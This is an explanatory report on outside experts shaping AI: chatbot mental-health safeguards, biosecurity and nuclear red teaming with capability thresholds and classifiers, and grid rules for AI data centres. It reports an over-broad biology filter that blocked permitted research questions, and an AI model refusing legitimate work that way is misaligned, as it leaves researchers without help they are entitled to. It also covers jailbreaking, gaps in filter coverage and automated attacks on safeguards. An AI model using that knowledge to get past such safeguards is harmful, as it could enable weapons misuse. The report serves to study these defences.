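Clinicians shaped OpenAI's changes, but a lawsuit probably affected their timing. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that it had worked with mental health experts for more than two years, so that work began well before the best-known case, a lawsuit from August 2025. Belanger (2025) wrote in *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* that OpenAI had been "scrambling" to make ChatGPT safer since the lawsuit accused the chatbot of acting as a teenager's "suicide coach".

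On 2 September, OpenAI announced a 120-day plan of improvements. *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower "reasoning" model, which followed safety rules more consistently. OpenAI released parental controls later that month and the improved GPT-5 in October.

OpenAI does not say the lawsuit prompted this work. In February 2026, when a California court combined several mental health cases against it into one proceeding and more were on the way, OpenAI said it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". It also asked people to reserve judgement because early court filings often leave out relevant facts. The order of events suggests that the lawsuit prompted the changes but does not prove it.

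State laws are a less likely explanation for the first changes, because OpenAI announced its plan before they applied, although the prospect of legislation may have added pressure. California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. A similar New York law took effect that November. Neither law specifies how reliably the protocol must work, so it would be hard to judge whether a banner that appeared for only some suicidal users complied.

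On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds, with tighter limits on content about self-harm and eating disorders. Parents with linked accounts already received alerts in a few high-risk situations, and OpenAI extended these to eating disorders (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Elgan objects that adults do not get the same protection by default. In October, a watchdog group found that some of the safeguards did not work as intended and that the product posed an "unacceptable risk" to children (ABC News, 2026, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*).

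### The expert council and "adult mode"

OpenAI also announced a council of outside experts on well-being on 14 October 2025. Its eight members were mostly researchers in psychology, psychiatry and technology use, and Belanger pointed out that none specialized in suicide prevention. OpenAI was separately consulting clinicians who worked in crisis intervention, which partly answered this criticism.

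The council members' clearest influence came before the council was formally established. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) reports that individual members helped it decide which parental controls to build first, and that their feedback shaped the tone of the messages parents receive when a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI also makes clear in the announcement that the council can only advise: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

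The limits of that role showed within hours, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, surprised the company's staff by announcing that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it, warning that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

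Altman defended OpenAI by saying it was not the "elected moral police of the world". Adults have a reasonable claim to decide what they read, but the argument depends on OpenAI being able to tell adults from children. At times, its age-detection system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million under-age users a week, that would be about 12 million children.

OpenAI postponed the feature in early March, saying it wanted to focus on other products and also citing internal concerns and technical problems. Later that month it put the project on hold indefinitely, saying it wanted to wait for long-term research (The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*). The council got the outcome it had asked for, but its January vote alone had not stopped the plan. Employees and investors had also objected, and investors had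 more power over the company than advisers without a veto.

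## Biosecurity and nuclear specialists testing general-purpose models

OpenAI's well-being council could object to a product but not set conditions for its release. Biosecurity specialists have come closer to setting such conditions. Since 2023, leading AI companies have asked them to judge whether a general-purpose model could help someone kill large numbers of people. Some companies have promised in advance to add stronger safeguards if the answer is yes.

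### How a fear becomes a release condition

The specialists begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, what they would have to do and where they would probably get stuck. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how the company and outside biosecurity experts defined which information was dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate the model would have to be and how often. An attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

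If a model gets each step of a ten-step plan right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten right in only 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per step, the figure is 60%. A small improvement in single answers can therefore make a whole plan far more likely to work, so developers need to test long tasks as well as single questions. Real plans are less fragile because a user can correct mistakes, but a beginner may not notice them.

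The experts then spent more than 150 hours over six months probing Anthropic's model through a secure connection that bypassed the public version's filters. They learned to jailbreak it, or get around its refusals. The model gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers frequently in some areas but seldom in most. Anthropic thought the model's help to a real attacker was probably small but could become a serious danger within two or three years.

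Few companies could repeat months of expert work for every new version, so Anthropic also developed quantitative tests of the model's abilities. It changed the model's training and added filters to the public version. These changes meet the test of influence in general terms, but outsiders can't link specific changes to specific findings because Anthropic kept the details secret for security reasons.

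Capability thresholds connect such tests to decisions. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the version in force in 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. In San Francisco, by contrast, no driverless cars were kept off the streets even though it was uncertain how they would cope with a city-wide blackout.

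### The precaution of May 2025

Anthropic's tests in early 2025 were inconclusive. The company's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a small controlled study in which beginners attempted weapons-related planning tasks. Those with the company's newest model did somewhat better than those without it, but even their best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Outside experts were divided about the model.

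That May, Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, with the extra safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time with only its ordinary protections, so the policy did lead Anthropic to treat two products differently.

The most visible new safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check questions and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around them. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to smuggle out a file as large as the weights unnoticed.

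Anthropic designed the safeguards to stop extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and especially "universal" jailbreaks, which unlock long chains of such help. It did not design them to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, or to stop every trick that works on one question. This scope follows from the experts' threat model, in which the danger lies in the whole chain.

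In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, OpenAI says testers should measure how much AI adds to existing resources, such as the internet. In its early 2024 study, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions using either the internet alone or both the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but these differences could easily have arisen by chance.

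By June 2025, OpenAI expected its next models to reach the high-risk class in its policy, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*. In July it applied the safeguards for that class to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm. Two competitors had made the same precautionary choice within about two months of each other.

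Both companies' policies compare what people can do with a model to what they could do without modern chatbots. This matters because a company that compared each model only with the previous one might find a small increase every time and never notice the total.

### The virology test and the novice trial

In April 2025, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. By September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 was scoring 58%, according to Anthropic.

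The models are clearly ahead, but their score, almost three times as high, exaggerates the gap. Each question contains several statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for judging all of them correctly. On a question with five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 75% of the time gets credit about 24% of the time, while someone who is right 90% of the time gets credit 59% of the time.

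The test shows that a model can work out what went wrong in an experiment when a specialist has described the problem well, but it can't show whether a beginner would notice the problem, describe it properly or have the manual skill to fix it.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models helped 153 novices with biology tasks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned the novices to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, which is not a significant difference.

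Because so few people succeeded, the trial could have missed a large effect. With about 77 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI raised the completion rate to about 22%, more than three times the rate without it. The AI group did better on four of five tasks, though not significantly. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled their success or reduced it by about a quarter.

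The trial is good evidence that AI models with high quiz scores did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in the summer of 2025. It is weak evidence about the models of December 2026, which are much more capable. Even a quick repeat of the trial would have this problem, because the results were published about six months after the experiment, and AI companies now release several models in that time.

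Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe shifting their effort from quizzing models on biology to testing whether they make people more able to do harm. Anthropic likewise calls for tests that involve real people and closely resemble the threat.

### Anthropic's threshold judgements in 2026

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon.

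In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It released the model to the public as Fable 5, with strong filters for biology and cybersecurity, and to approved users as Mythos 5, with looser filters.

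Caution led to many false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. The filter caught even people asking about their own laboratory results. In August, after consulting experts inside and outside the company, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and cut these diversions by about 85%. Fable 5 still did not answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design, which ruled it out for most drug development. Much of the burden therefore falls on vaccine researchers, whose work also protects people from pandemics.

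The September judgement on Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on expert opinion. Specialists worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). No specialist gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

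Anthropic also used a harmless task that called for similar skills. Five PhD biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Independent graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of other biologists, and one team without a plant-disease specialist beat a team with one on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

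This suggests that the model supplies much of the specialist knowledge a biologist lacks. But Anthropic judged that it could not replace a top expert, because it produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Users who knew how to challenge its advice found more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reached the same two conclusions. In November, the company again decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. In a new round of harmless planning exercises, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

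Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict but wanted to know what number would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The lack of a number is a serious weakness in a threshold. Anyone can tell that 40 seconds breaks the fire officers' 30-second limit, even though that limit may be hard to enforce. For CB-2, the company judges by weighing many results, so an outsider cannot tell how close a model came to the threshold.

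### A nuclear filter built from secret knowledge

Nuclear weapons pose an extra difficulty because the people who best understand the danger cannot legally tell a private company what they know. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, dealt with this.

NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment, then wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They worded the list so that they could legally share it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier.

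The two sides also needed a way to check the classifier. The NNSA could not share secrets as test questions, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from the NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier labelled them correctly, Anthropic made adjustments, and they repeated the process.

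In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Together these figures reveal the make-up of the test. All the errors were misses, so:

share of worrying prompts = overall error rate / miss rate = 3.8% / 5.2% ≈ 73%

If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. By the rule of three, a classifier that raises no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Even a much lower rate would matter in real use, because worrying conversations are so rare that false alarms could outnumber them, as in the example of a detector for suicidal users.

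In real use, the classifier produced false alarms when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, flagging some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. Nobody can calculate its miss rate in real use, because that would require knowing which conversations it missed. The 94.8% figure may also overstate its performance, since Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used prompts from the same process both to train the classifier and to test it.

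The NNSA's influence is as easy to trace as that of any experts in these cases. Its staff supplied the indicators and checked the results, and Anthropic put the filter into use, at first on a portion of Claude's conversations. The agency had a strong position because Anthropic could not have obtained the knowledge elsewhere. The request also had little effect on the company's business, since few customers need help with nuclear weapons design, whereas a biology filter affects many more paying users.

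### What red teaming cannot settle

Red teamers can find flaws but can't prove that none remain. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 gets past a model's filters. Testers who make 1,000 random attempts have a 90% chance of finding nothing, while attackers who make 50,000 have a 99% chance of getting through. Skilled testers and skilled attackers both do much better than chance. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human attacks on its biology filters in every comparison, so people had probably missed some weaknesses.

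Biologists are also unlikely to find out whether a filter is switched on everywhere. Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025, but they did not run until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that hired them could not have screened out a dangerous applicant. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of suspicious conversations.

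Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another AI model, which flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the danger in practice, but acknowledged that similar unknown gaps now seemed more likely. It corrected its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

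Another complaint is that the developer chooses the experts and scenarios, as it does when it consults clinicians about a chatbot. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model probably had not reached CB-2 but objected that the verdict may have rested on fewer than ten experts, including three for chemistry. Anthropic had given outside evaluators a version of the model to test for other dangers, but it did not disclose any outside testing for biological dangers. The review also suggested that one test understated the model's ability, because it estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

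Secrecy is a fair reason to keep the group small, since each additional expert learns where a model is dangerous, but it is a weaker reason to have no outside check. The NNSA, which had no commercial interest in the result, tested Claude without publishing anything hazardous.

Red teaming results also may not bind a developer, because the company that sets a threshold can change it, as Anthropic did in 2026. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" certain attackers, but now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* traces the new wording to the document that accompanied Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May. Within weeks, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached CB-2.

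Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new wording is more precise, and the old wording might have applied to any good reference library. But the timing looks bad, because the company redefined the limit just as its models were approaching it. Anthropic still restricted biology in both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1, so the specialists' concerns affected the terms of release even though neither model had formally crossed the limit. That protection was voluntary, and a competitor under more financial pressure might choose differently.

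Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Intent is hard to establish in such cases, because the same experiment may serve a vaccine or a weapon, and a transcript seldom proves which one the user had in mind.

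### Catastrophe in California and European law

When Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that company safety policies were voluntary. California has since made them partly binding. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, explain how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and follow what they have published. A company can still rewrite its thresholds but must publish any major change within 30 days and give its reasons.

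The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Until harmonised standards are ready, developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that follow it must use independent outside evaluators in most cases, which would address one of the main complaints about red teaming. One developer, Anthropic (2026), has proposed a legal duty to involve outside evaluators.

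| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | A significant effect on the EU market, public health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely; no number |
| Dangers it names | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model escaping its developer's or user's control | Help with the same weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; harmful manipulation |

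The scenario that biosecurity and nuclear specialists test for comes first on both lists, but neither list covers well a system that fails during a disaster it didn't cause. If a chatbot wrongly told thousands of people to stay put during a chemical spill and 60 of them died, the deaths would exceed SB 53's threshold. The event would still fall outside the law's definition, because the model had not helped to make a weapon, committed a crime or escaped control. Suicides after conversations with a chatbot would not count either, no matter how many there were, because each is a separate incident.

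The European definition is broader. Companies following the code are expected to look for risks beyond the four it names, and its examples include major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure. A company could therefore decide to test how its model advises people in a flood. But the AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's most advanced capabilities, so the definition fits a model that can supply dangerous knowledge better than one that is wrong or overloaded in an emergency. Separate parts of the Act cover high-risk uses such as emergency dispatch.

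SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The office also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires, but SB 53 gives it no power to set requirements for how a model behaves during such disasters.

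## Grid engineers and AI data centres that disconnect during faults

Grid operators, unlike California's emergency office, can make a data centre's electricity connection conditional on how it behaves during a disturbance, and AI developers cannot train or run models without electricity. The need to set such conditions became pressing in July 2024, when data centres in Virginia using about 1,500 megawatts (MW), more than a large nuclear reactor produces, disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously.

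### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 pm on 10 July, a lightning arrestor, which protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid, described the event in its *Incident Review*, published in January 2025. Protective equipment cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds, then automatically reconnected the line. Utilities set it up to do this because many faults are brief, such as a branch touching a wire. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit. After the first reconnection, the equipment at the two ends of the line reconnected at different times, which brought the total to six short circuits in 82 seconds.

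Each fault cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for up to 66 milliseconds. Data centres get through such dips with an uninterruptible power supply, usually a bank of batteries that takes over instantly and returns the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. But some sites also had controls that counted the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switched the site to its backup supply until someone reconnected it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

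Power stations were now producing more than customers were using. The surplus energy made their generators spin slightly faster, which raised the grid's frequency from its normal 60 hertz (Hz) to 60.047 Hz. Voltage also rose, to 7% above its nominal level, because less power was flowing through the lines. Operators lowered it by switching off capacitors, devices that keep voltage up when demand is heavy.

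Neither rise was dangerous, and the frequency settled in about four minutes. NERC was more worried about future events, because engineers had planned for the sudden loss of large power stations but not of so much demand. All the lost demand came from data centres, though NERC did not report how much of their work was AI.

### Sensible settings that fail together

Bauer (2025), in the NERC presentation *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, called the dip counter's setting "3 strikes you're out". The setting made sense for each owner, because repeated dips can mean that a nearby transformer or cable is failing, and the batteries last only long enough to cover a brief disturbance or start a generator. Switching to backup early uses some diesel, while switching too late could crash thousands of servers. Losing one 50 MW site would also make no visible difference to a grid carrying 100,000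 MW, but 30 such sites with the same setting would remove 1,500 MW of load at once. No owner could have found this correlated failure in their own records, which would have shown the safeguard working every time.

The utility's retries were reasonable too, since they can restore a line within seconds. NERC blamed most of the loss on the combination of retries and counters, and advised grid companies to consider data centres when setting up retries. Longer gaps between retries might have stopped the counters from reaching three, but would have kept lines out of service longer after brief faults.

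The same area lost about 1,500 MW again in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, it lost about 3,800 MW after a mechanical failure on a 230-kilovolt line. This was the largest such loss in the history of PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States. *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, on the operator's news site PJM Inside Lines, describes two waves of disconnections. The first, of 2,970 MW, came when the line failed. The voltage then rose, and another 1,099 MW of data centres disconnected in response. PJM cut generation and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes.

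Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the sites were disconnecting too early. Bernabeu added that wind and solar farms once had the same problem, because their owners had set the electronics to disconnect during minor disturbances. Grid engineers therefore recognised the problem and already had a name for the remedy, "ride-through", which means staying connected during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance.

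### The power swings of a training run

Data centres can also cause problems for the grid while connected. In a large training run, tens of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, work in sync. They calculate, pause to exchange results, then calculate again. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, an August 2025 paper by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that calculating takes much more power than exchanging results. The whole site's demand therefore swings with every cycle.

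Suppose 50,000 chips each use 500 watts less during a pause. If they all pause together, demand falls by 25 MW. If each chip paused half the time but at random moments, the rises and falls would mostly cancel out, and total demand would usually stay within about 0.1 MW of its average. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that answering users' questions does not cause similar swings. This is probably partly because the questions arrive at different times.

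Power stations cannot keep up with swings this fast. NVIDIA says they take between one and 90 minutes to respond when demand suddenly rises. Regular swings can also cause resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm build up into large oscillations that strain equipment.

Developers can smooth the swings with software. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a small program that keeps the chips' power use up during pauses. Engineers can turn it on with a single setting, and the team tried it on a region-scale training cluster. The drawback is that the extra electricity does no useful work.

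Nvidia has built power smoothing into its GB200 hardware. Operators can limit the ramp rate (how fast power use may rise or fall), set a minimum power level, and delay the drop in power use when work stops. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* objects that the smoothing features in some newer Nvidia racks last only one to two years, depending on use. Oracle was explaining why it had written its own software, so it had a reason to stress the hardware's faults.

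Energy storage inside the racks wastes less power. Suppose a site's demand instantly drops by 40 MW, but the grid allows changes of only 10 MW per second. The site must keep drawing power for another four seconds, tapering off steadily, and store what it doesn't use:

energy to store = drop² / (2 × ramp limit) = 40² / (2 × 10) = 80 megajoules

That is about 22 kilowatt-hours, less than many electric cars' batteries hold. But the storage must absorb power at up to 40 MW, so the difficulty is speed more than capacity. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, tested a 10-kilowatt unit that kept the ramp rate within a set range during training and needed no software changes. Its parts cost $3,500. At that price, 100 MW of computing would need 10,000 units and $35 million in parts, which seems modest beside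 the cost of the chips. However, a laboratory prototype is weak evidence about a whole site.

Developers started on these remedies before grid operators had set many limits on ramp rates. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) says PJM plans to set its own in early 2027. But the prospect of being refused a connection already mattered to developers. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes another rack-level design, calls the risk of blackouts from training "a major impediment to building new datacenters".

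### Alerts that could not reach the data centres

NERC ended its review of the 2024 event with basic questions, including whether its standards should cover large electricity users at all. In September 2025 it sent the industry a Level 2 alert, which is a set of recommendations. NERC (2026) concluded from the replies that computing demand could grow exponentially within four years and that the risks needed immediate action.

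On 4 May 2026, NERC issued the third Level 3 alert in its 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that sudden load losses and oscillations were happening within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. The alert set out seven "essential actions" on matters such as computer models of data centres, monitoring and protection settings.

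NERC wrote that recipients "must implement" the actions, but the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) that the actions are not mandatory and carry no penalties. Recipients did have to acknowledge the alert and answer 33 questions by 3 August. They were organisations registered with NERC, such as utilities and grid operators. Data centres as such were not registered, so the alert could prompt a utility to ask a data centre about its settings but could not make the data centre change them.

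The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards and makes them enforceable, wanted more certainty than voluntary deadlines could give. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest Virginia loss, FERC ordered NERC to file its first standards for computing loads by the end of the year and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027 (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026).

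The first standards cover connection studies and modelling data, operational data and communications, and protection coordination and monitoring (NERC, 2026). They do not include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects NERC to add in 2027. Better data should still help, because planning studies did not predict the load losses.

### The Texas rule

Texas has had a ride-through rule in force since August 2026. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, began working on it in 2023, after many incidents in which computing sites disconnected during ordinary voltage dips. A separate state law, SB 6, requires connection standards for new loads of 75 MW or more (Boldt, 2026, *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*). The law also sets expectations for large users to cut their demand in emergencies, but Texas RE's *Large Load Update* treats ride-through as a separate need.

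A sudden loss of demand is more dangerous in Texas because its grid is smaller than the eastern one. The immediate rise in frequency depends on how much energy the spinning generators store:

frequency rise per second = 60 × surplus power / (2 × stored energy)

Suppose a grid's generators store 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy and data centres using 2,600 MW disconnect. Frequency starts to rise at 0.39 Hz per second. On a grid with ten times the stored energy, it would rise at 0.039 Hz per second. The stored-energy figures are invented, but 2,600 MW is ERCOT's figure for the most demand its grid can safely lose at once, or 3,200 MW with help from batteries. The demand lost in Virginia in July 2026 exceeded both limits.

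The final rule, in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), sets how long a site must stay connected at each voltage.

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| 110–120% | 1 second |
| 90–110% | No time limit |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds |
| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35–50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

A site may reduce its power use during a deep dip, but it must return to at least 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. If its equipment has to count dips, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six in 90 seconds. All six Virginia dips in 2024 fell within these limits. ERCOT's filings do not give a source for the number six, but it matches the number of dips in Virginia. Dominion, the Virginia utility, likewise requires sites to withstand at least six retries of 50–70 milliseconds each, according to Egan and Choi.

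### What the developers objected to

Data centre companies and ERCOT debated the rule in public filings titled *NOGRR Comments* (a NOGRR is a proposed change to the Texas grid's operating guide). Matos (2026), writing for Google, warned that compliance could require multi-billion-dollar redesigns and take years. Google's computers could already ride through dips to about 35% of normal voltage, which Google estimated would cover more than 90% of faults. For deeper dips, Google wanted eight seconds to recover instead of two.

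Those six seconds matter because, in the Texas example, frequency would rise by 0.8 Hz in two seconds and by more than 3 Hz in eight if nothing else on the grid responded. Real power stations would slow the rise, but ERCOT kept the two-second limit.

The Data Center Coalition, which represents owners and operators, also wanted sites to be allowed to disconnect after 0.02 seconds when the voltage fell below 35%. Poursoltan (2026) argued for the coalition that such dips would probably come only from a rare type of fault right beside a site. Gravois (2026), for ERCOT, replied that this was the likely cause but that engineers must plan for it, because several neighbouring sites could disconnect together. ERCOT had the better argument, because the Virginia dips went as low as 25% and lasted longer than 0.02 seconds. The coalition's wording could therefore have let some sites stay disconnected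 in the event that prompted the concern.

The high-voltage requirement was harder to settle. ERCOT had proposed that sites endure 110–120% of normal voltage for two seconds. Poursoltan wrote that this could ruin power supplies, corrupt data and even cause fires, and asked for half a second. ERCOT settled on one second. It would not go lower because data centres that disconnect during a voltage dip can push the voltage up afterwards, causing others to disconnect too. Four months later, the second wave of data centre disconnections in Virginia happened in much this way.

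The companies improved the rule on some points. Computers need roughly constant power, and power is voltage multiplied by current, so a site at 70% voltage draws about 143% of its normal current (1/0.7). ERCOT's original 125% cap on current would have forced such a site to reduce its load or switch to backup. After the coalition pointed this out and two engineering groups agreed, ERCOT raised the cap to 150%. It also let cooling equipment disconnect below 35% voltage, because it had not seen much cooling load drop out in typical disturbances.

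The two sides disagreed most about whether suitable equipment existed. Gravois reported that two manufacturers, Eaton and Vertiv, had confirmed that their products could meet the proposal, and that several developers were close to meeting it. Matos replied that suppliers had mostly shown test data, not full-scale installations. Neither side's claims are enough to settle the question, because the manufacturers stood to sell more equipment and Google stood to save money.

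The coalition also asked ERCOT to extend the deadline for reaching the milestones that exempt a site, from 14 November 2025 to 30 June 2026. ERCOT refused because it had approved another 3,584 MW of large loads between November and March, enough on their own to exceed the grid's safe limit if they all disconnected together. But much of the 22,073 MW that ERCOT had already approved by November could be exempt, so the rule leaves much of the existing danger in place. ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) says that older sites that cannot comply may have to reduce their power use at times, which at least limits how much demand could disconnect at once.

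Some opponents denied that ERCOT had any authority over electricity customers. Bigbee (2026) rejected this on ERCOT's behalf, and the state's utility commission approved the rule on 9 July. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reported that opponents might still sue.

### What was binding by December 2026

| Measure | Whom it covers | Ride-through required? | Position in early December 2026 |
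|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's Level 3 alert | Utilities, grid operators and other registered bodies | No | Answers were compulsory, the actions were not |
| Texas ride-through rule | Large computing sites without an exemption | Yes | In force since 1 August |
| NERC's first standards | Computing loads of 50 MW or more, connected at 100 kilovolts or above | No | Awaiting federal approval |
| PJM's proposal | New and existing computing sites of 50 MW or more | Yes | Awaiting federal approval |

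Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that NERC's standards passed their final industry ballot in October. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM both submitted proposals to FERC in November.

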